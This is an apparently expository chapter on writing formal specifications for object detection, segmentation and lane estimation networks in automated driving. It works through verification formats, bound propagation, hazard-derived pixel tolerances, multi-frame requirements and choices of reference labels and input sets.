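# Formal specifications for object detection, segmentation and lane estimation in driving

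## What a specification for a perception network has to say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to processor designs, railway signalling and flight software, where someone writes down the required behaviour before the system is built. Modern driving systems rely heavily on neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on examples. Their perception networks turn camera images into a description of where other road users are, what each part of the image shows and where the lane runs. Tools can prove facts about neural networks, but they need a requirement to prove, and perception networks do not come with one. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of a wildfire detector, traces this to training, since developers state the behaviour of traditional software explicitly, whereas a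 network learned from data has no direct formal specification of what it should compute.

### Boxes, pixel labels and lane lines

An object detector outputs a list of detections, each with a rectangular box (four numbers, usually two opposite corners in pixel coordinates), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. The system compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to keep the box. Evaluators compare the list with the ground truth, the answer taken as correct, which comes from a human label or a simulator's known state. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a scheme for proving how well a vehicle's perception works, uses the common rule that a detection matches a real object only if their classes agree and their boxes overlap by at least a set amount.

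For each pixel, a semantic segmentation network computes one score per class (road, pavement, pedestrian and so on) and assigns the class with the highest score. The output does not separate objects of the same class, so two pedestrians standing shoulder to shoulder form one patch.

Lane estimation networks differ in their output format. Some mark the pixels that belong to a lane line, much as in segmentation. Others output either the coefficients of a curve or a set of points, typically the horizontal position of the line at fixed image rows. A steering controller cannot use any of these directly, because it works with the distance in metres between the car and the centre of the lane.

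In this example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian, 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, is 30 m ahead. The camera sits 1.5 m above flat ground and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so an object's size in pixels is 1,000 times its real size divided by its distance. The pedestrian is therefore about $1000 \times 1.7 / 30 \approx 57$ pixels tall and $1000 \times 0.5 / 30 \approx 17$ pixels wide. A detector should put a box of roughly that size around the pedestrian, with the right class and a high enough score. A segmentation network should label the pixels of the pedestrian's silhouette.

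### A set of images and a condition

A formal specification for a network is a set of inputs together with a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in the set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general form as

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

Here $x$ is an image, flattened into $m$ numbers (one per pixel and colour channel), and $f(x)$ is the network's output. $P$ defines the input set and $Q$ the acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement by searching for a counterexample, which is an image for which $P(x)$ holds and $Q(f(x))$ fails. One counterexample refutes the specification. If the verifier can show that none exists, the specification holds.

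The word "every" separates this from testing, though people use the vocabulary loosely. *Hermes Seal* has a passage headed "Formal Verification of Object Detection", but there the vehicle proves a minimum precision and recall on a finite set of challenge images, and that it detected every object flagged as safety-critical in them. This proves the outcome of a test and covers no image outside the challenge set, even one that differs from a member by a single grey level.

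In practice a specification is a text file, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the standard format. The file declares the network's inputs and outputs, then constrains them with assertions, usually a lower and an upper bound for each input and some inequalities on the outputs. The network stays in a separate file, so that the tool can check the same model that the car will run. The assertions describe a counterexample, so the author has to negate the requirement. To prove that a pedestrian's score stays above 0.5, the author asserts that some image in the set gives a score of 0.5 or less, and the requirement is proved if the tool finds this impossible. A mistake in the negation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that authors had to do this negation by hand, and that a requirement which takes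 one line of mathematics ran to a couple of thousand lines for an image of 792 numbers.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers: verified, falsified (with a counterexample) or unknown, which includes running out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring at the field's annual competition. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for an unknown, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the offending input, and the organisers run that input through the network. Anybody can check a counterexample this way, but there is no such quick check for a "verified" answer, so its reliability depends on the tool. The organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term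 goal.

Most leading verifiers use bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the layers to get a range that must contain every output. Suppose a toy network has two brightness inputs, $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its first layer computes $u = a - b$ and $v = a + b$, and its output is a score $s = u + v$. $u$ is smallest when $a$ is smallest and $b$ is largest, and largest in the opposite case, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Similarly, $v$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the two ranges puts $s$ between 0.6 and 1.4. If the specification requires a score of at least 0.5, this range verifies it for infinitely many input pairs. If it requires at least 1.0, the trial input $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.1$ gives a score of 0.8 and falsifies it. If it requires at least 0.7, the range is too wide to verify it and no trial input will violate it, so the answer is unknown.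 The requirement does hold, because $u + v = 2a$, which is never below 0.8. The method misses this because it bounds $u$ and $v$ separately, which allows a score of 0.6 even though that would need $b$ to be 0.3 and 0.1 at once.

One standard repair is to split the input set and bound each part. Cutting the range of $b$ in half raises the lower bound to 0.7 on both sides, which is enough. The other standard repair is to carry linear formulas in $a$ and $b$ through the layers, so that $b$ cancels. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools at the 2026 competition combine the two on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

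That success rate makes the technique look somewhat better than it is, because many of the networks are small compared with those used in cars. Real networks also have non-linear steps between layers, where bounds loosen further and the number of splits can grow very quickly. α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 14% of 10,000 questions about one image classifier in the competition's material, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each, even though the classifier worked on tiny pictures and was trained to be easier to certify.

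Sampling a network's outputs does not give a guaranteed bound on them. The competition entry SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das, estimates the output range from carefully chosen trial inputs and reports success if the estimate contains no violation. Das describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may extend beyond the samples. On a benchmark of 21 questions about generated images of a vehicle ahead, SobolBox received penalties for two wrong answers.

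### Why "detects pedestrians correctly" is not a specification

Specifications are easy to write for ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. It is a family of small networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding a collision. Their five inputs include the distance to the intruding aircraft, its angle and its speed, so an engineer can express a safety requirement directly using bounds on the inputs. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict".

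The input set is harder to define for camera images. For "detects pedestrians correctly", it would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian, but an image is an array of pixel values, and nobody has a formula that separates the arrays that show a pedestrian from those that don't. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so there would be little need to train one. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that, for learned systems in general, a specification should cover the inputs the network will meet in operation, but that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. Specifications usually replace it with small regions around existing images.

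The output half of the requirement is easier to specify. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it would be unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colour, but easy to state that a lane detector should ultimately produce an estimate $s_{est}$ of the true distance $s$ between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, with the error $|s - s_{est}|$ below some bound. However, $s$ is a property of the road, and the network receives only pixels, so Mitra and colleagues hold that network verifiers cannot check this relation. That is true of a network alone, but not of a network combined with a model that computes the image from the scene.

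What a verifier can take as it stands is a claim about one photograph: this image plus small noise keeps its answer. Cordeiro and colleagues give it the form

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the given image, $x$ any disturbed version of it, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small constants. If $\epsilon$ limits the change in each pixel value, the input set is just a list of lower and upper bounds, exactly what the file format and bound propagation handle best. The set is far from trivial. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 numbers, and if each may stay put or move one grey level up or down, the number of possible images has nearly 3,900 digits.

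This is a stability property, also called local robustness. It requires the output to stay close to a reference when one image is slightly disturbed. A correctness property requires the output to be within a tolerance of the ground truth for every input in a described set of scenes. A detector can be stable without being correct. If the reference is the network's output on the undisturbed image, a detector that misses the pedestrian at 30 m in that image and in every noisy copy is stable, and a verifier can prove it.

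For boxes, "close" needs a measure, and the customary one is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b_0, b_1) = \frac{\text{area}(b_0 \cap b_1)}{\text{area}(b_0) + \text{area}(b_1) - \text{area}(b_0 \cap b_1)}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a predicted box has corners (0, 0) and (3, 2), with area 6, and the true box has corners (2, 1) and (5, 4), with area 9. They share the unit square between (2, 1) and (3, 2), so the IoU is $1/(6 + 9 - 1) = 1/14$, or about 0.07, a very poor match. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use IoU to define stability for a detector that finds runways from an approaching aircraft. The highest-scoring box must keep an IoU of at least $t$ with the true box under all permitted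 disturbances of an image. The worst case is difficult to compute because IoU is not linear in the corner coordinates.

They use the ground truth as the reference, so a detector that misses the runway cannot pass. They also assume that the disturbance does not move the true box, which is reasonable for noise or a change of brightness. The specification still covers only one image and its near neighbours. In driving, a proof for a pedestrian at 30 m would not cover the same pedestrian at 29 m.

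### Where the network ends

A detection network rarely outputs the list of boxes that a planner receives. The network in the competition's detection benchmark, a cut-down version of the YOLO detector, takes a 52-by-52-pixel image and returns a block of 125 × 13 × 13 numbers, the raw output tensor. This tensor encodes five candidate boxes for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, 845 in all, with their positions, confidence scores and class scores. Ordinary code then discards the low-scoring candidates and runs non-maximum suppression, which deletes lower-scoring boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. The benchmark's specification covers only the raw output tensor. It requires that, under any permitted disturbance, at least one candidate still predicts the same object with a score above the threshold, but it doesn't require that candidate to survive the later processing.

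Most tools also stop before post-processing, partly for technical reasons. Bound propagation requires a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, while a clean-up routine branches and returns a list whose length depends on the image. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, could not support operations whose output shape depends on the input. Benchmark designers often work around such limits by changing the network. In a database-systems benchmark, one larger network replaced a tree of networks because tools could not handle the switch that chose the next network. A power-grid benchmark includes the calculation of constraint violations in the network as extra layers. Perception benchmarks can also add post-processing as extra layers, wherever it is plain arithmetic.

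The amount of processing after the network depends on the output. Segmentation needs almost no further processing, because a pixel keeps its class as long as its score for that class exceeds all the others, a condition expressed by a few linear inequalities on the raw output tensor. Lane estimation can need much more, since code may have to fit a curve through marked pixels and then convert it to metres on the road using the camera's height and angle. A specification in metres has to include that conversion. Otherwise its condition is in pixels, and a proof about the network cannot show how far an error in the assumed camera angle shifts the car's estimate of the lane.

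## Deriving the tolerance from a driving hazard

A specification must state how much error the output may have, and in driving that limit should come from analyzing the accident it is meant to prevent. Safety engineers start with the hazard (here, the car hits a pedestrian), decide which objects in which zone could be involved, and calculate the range at which the network must report them. The same calculation gives the largest position error the planner can tolerate and how many frames it can wait for a report.

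*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure of this kind. Engineers first write a requirement for the perception component without mentioning machine learning, then translate it into something they can measure on a network's output. The measurable requirement must concern outputs that the hazard analysis has linked to safety, so a generic accuracy score is not enough. Reviewers can check the translation on paper, as they did in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The guidance also suggests simulating a vehicle whose perception meets the requirement, to see whether the vehicle still behaves safely.

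### Which objects matter, and which facts about them

Most of what a camera sees cannot be part of the accident. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts an object as safety-critical when it is closer than its safety distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for the gaps a car should keep. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, 2023) gives a more general test, worked out for motorways, which treats an object as irrelevant if it does not limit the car's safe actions. *Safe Perception* (2022) sets a weaker requirement that covers only the closest object in each lane within a safety zone. This rule suits queues of traffic better than pedestrians, because a pedestrian on the pavement is in no lane until they step off it. Even in traffic, the closest car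 may swerve away and reveal a stopped one.

Avoiding a collision may also require less information than detectors output. *Perception Simplex* (2022) reduces the required information to the obstacle's distance, within a bounded error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It omits class and three-dimensional size. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) explains that a controller that has to reach a destination without entering any obstacle needs only the combined region the obstacles occupy, which labels do not change.

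This works for stationary obstacles, but a pedestrian can walk into the car's path during the roughly three seconds it takes to stop, and planners often use the class to predict such movement. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite the 2018 Uber test car accident in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system never settled on one class, so the car could not predict the pedestrian's path. A specification can therefore ignore the class of a pedestrian already standing in the lane, as in the example scene, but not of one about to enter it.

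### The example scene in metres and pixels

The car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Suppose that its planner waits for three consecutive detections at 10 frames per second, that computing and building up brake pressure take another 0.5 s, and that the car then brakes at 7 m/s². It needs

$$13.9 \times 0.5 \;+\; 13.9 \times 0.3 \;+\; \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \;\approx\; 6.9 + 4.2 + 13.8 \;=\; 24.9 \text{ m}.$$

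These values are close to published ones. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian and cyclist safety, takes a braking rate of 7.72 m/s² from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP and also requires three consecutive frames to avoid false alarms.

Suppose also that the planner aims to stop 5 m short of the pedestrian's estimated position. Detection then has to begin at about 30 m. Any overestimate of the distance has to stay below this 5 m margin, because the planner starts to brake only when the estimated distance falls to 30 m. If it places the pedestrian at 35 m when the true distance is 30 m, it brakes 5 m too late and the car stops where the pedestrian stands.

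An underestimate makes the car stop early, which is safe for the pedestrian but not always for the traffic behind. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures both missed objects and false alarms by the constant deceleration they would require, given the reaction time. For 19 seconds in one recording, a phantom object stayed about 25 m ahead of a car moving at 8 m/s. It required a deceleration of between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s², far less than the 7 m/s² in the example scene.

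The network outputs pixels, so the 5 m needs converting. On flat ground, a point on the road at distance $d$ appears $1{,}000 \times 1.5 / d = 1{,}500/d$ pixels below the horizon. The feet of a pedestrian at 30 m are 50 pixels below it, and at 35 m they would be 42.9 pixels below it. If the planner reads the distance from the lower edge of the box, that edge may sit at most about 7 pixels too high. Let $X_d$ be the set of images that show the pedestrian at distance $d$, and $y(x)$ the number of pixels between the horizon and the lower edge of the predicted box in image $x$. The requirement is

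$$\forall x \in X_d:\quad y(x) > \frac{1{,}500}{d+5}.$$

For a given distance, this is a single linear inequality on one coordinate, which verifiers handle more easily than IoU. It assumes that the detector still outputs a box for the pedestrian, and it does not constrain the other three edges, so it does not translate directly into an IoU threshold. The tolerance in pixels also varies with distance. 5 m corresponds to 15 pixels at 20 m and to less than 3 pixels at 50 m, so a fixed pixel limit would be too strict for near pedestrians or too loose for distant ones.

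The inequality is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

- The road is flat and the camera is level. A tilt of 0.4 degrees shifts the image by 7 pixels and uses up the whole tolerance, and a car's nose dips when it brakes.
- The pedestrian's feet are visible. If a kerb or a parked car hides the lowest 30 cm, the visible part ends 40 pixels below the horizon, which the planner would read as 37.5 m.
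- The distance from the camera equals the distance from the bumper. If the bumper is 2 m further forward and the planner does not correct for it, the tolerance falls to 4.5 pixels.
- The pedestrian does not walk towards the car.
- The speed, the delay and the grip of the road are as stated.

The last assumption matters most. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Braking at 7 m/s² takes a coefficient of about 0.71, so the example assumes a dry road. Changing one value at a time gives:

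| Change to the example scene | Detection must begin at | Lower edge may be too high by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 7 pixels |
| Speed of 60 km/h | 38 m | 5 pixels |
| Ten frames to confirm instead of three | 40 m | 4 pixels |
| Friction coefficient of 0.25 | 55 m | 2 pixels |

On the slippery road, the pedestrian is only 31 pixels tall when detection has to begin. A proof that the network meets the 7-pixel requirement would still be valid, but it would no longer be evidence that the car stops in time. Even on a dry road, the proof covers only the network, and accounting for the planner and brakes requires an argument about the whole vehicle.

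### Published requirements for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, carried out a similar derivation for an autonomous car in British daylight traffic. The vehicle has to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived three performance requirements for the detector:

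- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it (within one metre) in their correct position.
- In a video sequence, it misses an object in no more than 1 in 5 frames.
- It places pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position.

They give a reason for each number. The 50 m is the distance needed to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, where the car loses about 20 km/h per second. They chose the frame limit because a later component ignores changes that last a single frame. They judged 50 cm to be a sufficient safety margin.

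The 50 m figure does not follow from the reason given for it. Braking from 60 km/h at that rate takes 3 seconds and 25 m. A car would cover 50 m in that time only if it did not slow down. The error is on the safe side, and the extra 25 m could allow for reaction time, but requirements should include their arithmetic so that such errors are visible.

The 50 cm limit is the same in every direction. With the example scene's camera and a pedestrian at 50 m, an error of 50 cm across the road shifts the pedestrian by 10 pixels in the image, while 50 cm along the road shifts the feet by 0.3 pixels. No detector places a box that precisely, although the scenario's stereo camera can measure distance in another way. The AMLAS guidance refines the crossing example into a limit of 5 pixels on position and an accuracy of at least 0.93 for detecting people. Five pixels is too loose for distance, because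 a lower edge 5 pixels too high makes a pedestrian at 50 m appear 60 m away.

Two further requirements apply to the boxes that people draw when they label the training and test images. Each box has to contain the whole pedestrian, because a label that cuts off an arm could hide an error of more than 50 cm. It may also be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian, which rules out enormous boxes that would mark free road as occupied. Hawkins and colleagues later applied the 10% limit to the boxes that the network outputs.

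Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a public dataset and a small detector against their list. Most pedestrians in the dataset were much closer than 50 m, and no image came from Britain. The detector's miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 47% for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. They could not test the 1-in-5 limit. The miss rates are now out of date, but the higher rate for smaller pedestrians matters for the example scene, where the pedestrian is 57 pixels tall when detection has to begin.

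Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give a newer worked example, for stop signs, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They start from the number of signs a careful human driver might miss per 1,000 miles. Given the frame rate and the stopping distance, they require correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m, a position within 1.2 m of the truth, and a false detection in fewer than 1% of frames. They then replace all three requirements with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed objects, false detections and box overlap over a whole test set.

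That last step loses much of the safety content, because an average over a test set does not limit the error in any single image. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that any overlap too low for the score also means a position error above 1.2 m, but this would show only that the score is not too strict. Safety requires the converse, that every position error above 1.2 m produces a failing overlap.

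### Requirements over several frames

Perception requirements often allow occasional misses because the tracker, the software that links detections over time, can bridge short gaps. The tolerable length of a gap depends on the system. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. In the motorway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s, and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

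The usual form is "in $k$ of $n$ frames". If $D_i$ is 1 when the detector reports the pedestrian in frame $i$ and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

$$D_t + D_{t+1} + \dots + D_{t+n-1} \ge k \quad \text{for every starting frame } t.$$

The example scene shows why the words "for every starting frame" matter. Its planner needs three consecutive detections. If they are complete three frames later than planned, the car stops 0.9 m from the pedestrian, and one more frame of delay makes it hit the pedestrian. The three detections must therefore fall within the first six frames, which the car records between 30 m and 23 m from the pedestrian. Requiring detections in four of every five consecutive frames guarantees this, because any two misses are then at least five frames apart. A limit of "no more than 1 in 5 frames" missed could mean this rule, but it could also mean counting in separate blocks,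 frames 1 to 5 and then 6 to 10. Under that reading, the detector may miss frames 3 and 6, which leaves no run of three detections in the first six frames.

A percentage requirement is weaker still, because it allows the misses to be consecutive. A car driving at 50 km/h with a camera at 30 frames per second records about 173 frames over the last 80 m before a stop sign, so a 95% requirement permits eight misses in a row. Miss rates also can't be multiplied across successive frames, because those frames show nearly the same picture. A detector that misses one frame in ten will miss three in a row more often than once in a thousand times.

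Logicians have built languages for such requirements. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, can refer to the objects in a video frame, their classes and confidence scores, and the time between frames. It cannot express overlap or occlusion. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added these in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). One of their examples requires that some car in the current frame reaches a class probability above 90% within 1.5 seconds:

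$$\exists id@x.\;\big(C(id)=\text{car} \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,(\tau - x \le 1.5 \;\wedge\; P(id) > 0.9)\big).$$

The first part picks an object and stores the current time as $x$. $C$ and $P$ are the object's class and its probability, $\Diamond$ means "now or in some later frame", and $\tau$ is the time of that frame. Another of their requirements is that each newly detected object must get a class within one second and keep it afterwards. A cyclist in the public KITTI driving dataset violates this requirement because its class changes to pedestrian two frames later. If the requirement proves too strict, they suggest relaxing it to a correct class in at least four of five frames.

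*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks formulas of this kind while a simulated car drives. One requires that any object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the image margins, was also present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Another requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area. As printed, however, the second formula only requires that the previous frame contain some object for which the boxes overlap *if* it is the same object. Any other object in that frame satisfies this, so the formula can hold while the box jumps across the image. The "if" should be "and".

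These tools are monitors, which check whether one stream of detections satisfied a formula. Unlike a verifier, a monitor covers only the images that the camera recorded. Balakrishnan and colleagues' monitor took less than a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view. Many of the formulas need no ground truth, which saves labeling costs but limits them to checking consistency. For example, a detector that never reports the pedestrian still satisfies both the class rule and the overlap rule.

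A verifier could check a $k$-of-$n$ requirement using $n$ copies of the network side by side and a description of which image sequences can occur. Proving detection in every frame separately is simpler and implies any $k$-of-$n$ rule, but it is stricter than the planner needs, and one difficult frame makes the proof fail.

### Separate limits or one joint limit

A hazard usually limits a combination of outputs. Suppose a second network estimates the position of the horizon. The distance to the pedestrian then depends on the gap between the box edge and the horizon, and the estimated gap may be at most 7 pixels too small. An engineer who wants a separate limit for each network could let the box edge be 3.5 pixels too high and the horizon 3.5 pixels too low. These limits are safe but too strict, because if both outputs are 10 pixels too high, the box edge fails its limit even though the distance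 is still right. Lane estimation raises the same choice between joint and separate limits, since the errors at several points on a line together determine how much sideways room the car has left before it leaves its lane.

Separate limits sometimes give up no tolerance. In the example scene, the planner starts to brake once it has confirmed the pedestrian and the believed distance requires braking. The delays from late confirmation and from overestimating the distance overlap instead of adding up, so the car can tolerate three late frames and an overestimate of almost 5 m at once.

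*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) measures what is lost when a joint limit is split into separate limits for each keypoint. Its test case is a network that locates 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft, from which another program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation. The tolerance on that calculation is 10 degrees for each rotation and 4, 4 and 20 m for the three directions of displacement, all multiplied by a factor α. A linear approximation converts this tolerance into a joint limit on the 46 keypoint coordinates. An older method, from 2025, gives each keypoint its own limits. In a toy case with two keypoints, the joint limit requires the sum of the four coordinate errors to be between −1 and 1, while the older method allows one coordinate to move by a pixel either way and fixes the other three.

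The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and takes a 64-by-64-pixel image. Luo and Liu pasted people or vehicles into 200 photographs. Each input set contains a photograph, one to four altered copies and all blends of them. The verifier first bounds the network's outputs. A second program then searches within those bounds for an output that breaks the joint limit. If none exists, the requirement holds. If the search finds one, the answer is unknown, because the bounds may include outputs the network cannot produce.

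The table shows the share of photographs each method verified with one pasted object that does not touch the aircraft. The last column gives the share in which all 100 random blends passed, which is an upper bound on the share that any method could prove.

| Factor α | Joint limit | Separate limits | Random blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
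| 0.1 | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

At half the original tolerance, almost everything is provable with joint limits and little or nothing with separate limits. Some of the difference may come from the older method's encoding, which treats each position in a coarsened image as a class. The joint method's advantage is smaller for harder inputs. When four objects overlap the aircraft, it verifies 51.6% at the original tolerance, compared with 31.0% for separate limits, and takes 231 seconds on average instead of 66.

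Even the joint proofs cover only the keypoints. Claiming that the orientation is within 10 degrees would also require a bound on the error of the linear approximation that produced the limits. The flat-ground formula in the example scene needs error bounds too. An engineer has to bound the slope of the road and the tilt of the camera, then subtract their effect from the 7 pixels to find how much error the network is allowed.

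## Choosing the reference answer and the images covered

The requirement on the pedestrian's feet compares the predicted box's lower edge with the true distance for every image in $X_d$, the set of images showing the pedestrian at distance $d$. Before a verifier can check this requirement, an engineer must decide where the true distance comes from and replace $X_d$ with a set that can be described mathematically. Many engineers make both choices by default because most tools need only a photograph and a noise radius.

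### Label, clean output or simulator state

The reference can be a human label, the clean output (what the network outputs on the undisturbed image) or the known state of a simulator. Using the clean output takes the least work because nobody has to label anything, but comparing against it doesn't show whether the network is right.

A broken pedestrian detector might compute its score as $s = 0.1 + 0.2m$, where $m$ is the average brightness of the image, from 0 to 1. The score never exceeds 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 this detector misses every pedestrian. If a photograph of the pedestrian at 30 m has an average brightness of 0.4, its score is 0.18. Noise that changes each pixel by up to 0.05 keeps $m$ between 0.35 and 0.45, and $s$ between 0.17 and 0.19. A verifier can therefore prove that the score stays within 0.01 of its clean value and that the decision never changes. If the label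 is the reference instead, the condition is $s \ge 0.5$, and the photograph violates it even without noise.

A network that ignores its input is perfectly stable, so a worse detector can earn more proofs when the clean output is the reference. One remedy is to count only images that the network gets right, as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do for classifiers. The clean output and the label are then the same class. Boxes rarely match so exactly, and the difference has to be added. If $x_0$ is the clean image, $y$ the position of the predicted edge and $y^*$ its true position, then

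$$|y(x) - y^*| \;\le\; |y(x) - y(x_0)| + |y(x_0) - y^*|.$$

In the example scene, the edge can be at most about 7 pixels too high. If it is 3 pixels too high in the clean image, a proof that noise moves it by at most 4 pixels is enough. If it is already 5 pixels too high, the same proof allows an error of 9 pixels, and the planner could take a distance of 30 m to be 37 m.

Human labels also contain errors. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four well-known datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. The re-annotation found 60% more objects in the KITTI driving dataset than the original labels contain, partly because the original annotators deliberately skipped some regions. Among KITTI objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, missing boxes equaled 2.4% of the original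 label count and misplaced boxes 5.5%. For Cityscapes, another driving dataset, the figures were 3.6% and 2.1%.

Missing labels are easy to overlook in verification, because engineers usually write one specification per labelled object. A pedestrian without a label gets no specification, so it is counted as neither verified nor falsified. A misplaced label leads to a proof about the wrong box. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) studied only KITTI's pedestrians and found at least 18% of labels missing or misplaced, where "misplaced" meant an IoU below 0.5. That limit is lenient, since shifting the example pedestrian's 57-pixel box up by 18 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.52 but makes the feet appear to be 47 m away.

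In the same study, annotators answered separately whether each box contained a real human and whether that human was standing or walking. The study then multiplied the shares who said yes to each question to get the probability that the box contained a pedestrian. If 10 of 11 annotators see a human and 9 of 11 see one standing or walking, that probability is 0.74. An engineer could require detection only above a threshold such as 0.8, but this would exclude the pedestrians who are hardest to see.

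The opposite error also occurs. *AutoVDC* (2025), a tool for cleaning datasets, flagged KITTI labels on objects too heavily occluded to be visible in the camera image. A detector could satisfy a specification built on such a label only by guessing. A simulator's state has no errors from hand-drawn labels, but it also includes pedestrians hidden behind parked vans, so the specification needs a rule for how much of a person must be visible before the detector is required to find them.

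### Disturbances that move the true answer

Pixel noise doesn't move a pedestrian, but it can make the pedestrian invisible. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk differs from the road behind by 20 grey levels out of 255. Noise of 10 levels per pixel can lighten the pedestrian and darken the road until they match. The input set then contains an image in which no pedestrian is visible, but the specification still requires a detection. A noise radius that is harmless in daylight can therefore make the specification impossible to meet at dusk.

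Camera motion moves the true box. Turning the example camera by 1 degree shifts the middle of the picture by $1{,}000 \times \tan 1° \approx 17$ pixels, the full width of the pedestrian. If the reference stays fixed, a detector that follows the pedestrian fails and one that does not follow passes. The reference therefore has to depend on the disturbance:

$$\forall \kappa \in B:\quad |f(x_\kappa) - y^*(\kappa)| \le \tau.$$

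Here $\kappa$ is the disturbance (such as the angle), $B$ its permitted range, $x_\kappa$ the resulting image, $f$ the network's output, $y^*(\kappa)$ the true answer for that image and $\tau$ the tolerance. When a pedestrian is partly occluded, the engineer must decide whether the true box surrounds the whole pedestrian or only the visible part, because including hidden feet can shift the lower edge by more than $\tau$.

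### Seven kinds of input set

The table compares the sets in use. A free dimension is a number that can vary independently within the set.

| Input set | Free dimensions | Contains, though no camera could record it | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on every pixel | One per pixel and colour: 8,112 at 52 by 52 pixels, 6.2 million in full HD | Noise arranged pixel by pixel to mislead the network | Any change of scene; even shifting a sharp edge by one pixel |
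| Brightness and contrast | 2 | Sun, shade and headlights all changing by the same rule | Shadows, glare, wet roads |
| Occlusion of a region | 1 for a grey patch that fades in; 510 for any content over the pedestrian's lowest 30 cm | Half-transparent patches; static inside a perfect rectangle | Obstacles of other shapes or in other places |
| Line between two rendered images | 1 | Double exposures | The real scenes in between |
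| Images from a learned generator | The scene variables plus any inputs for appearance, often 2 to 4 in all | Smeared or distorted objects | Whatever the training images lacked |
| Images defined through a simulator | One per scene parameter that varies, from 1 to thousands | Artificial textures and light | Whatever the simulator does not model |
| Images selected by a learned characterizer | One per neuron in a chosen layer | Combinations of neuron values that no image produces | Images that the characterizer fails to recognise |

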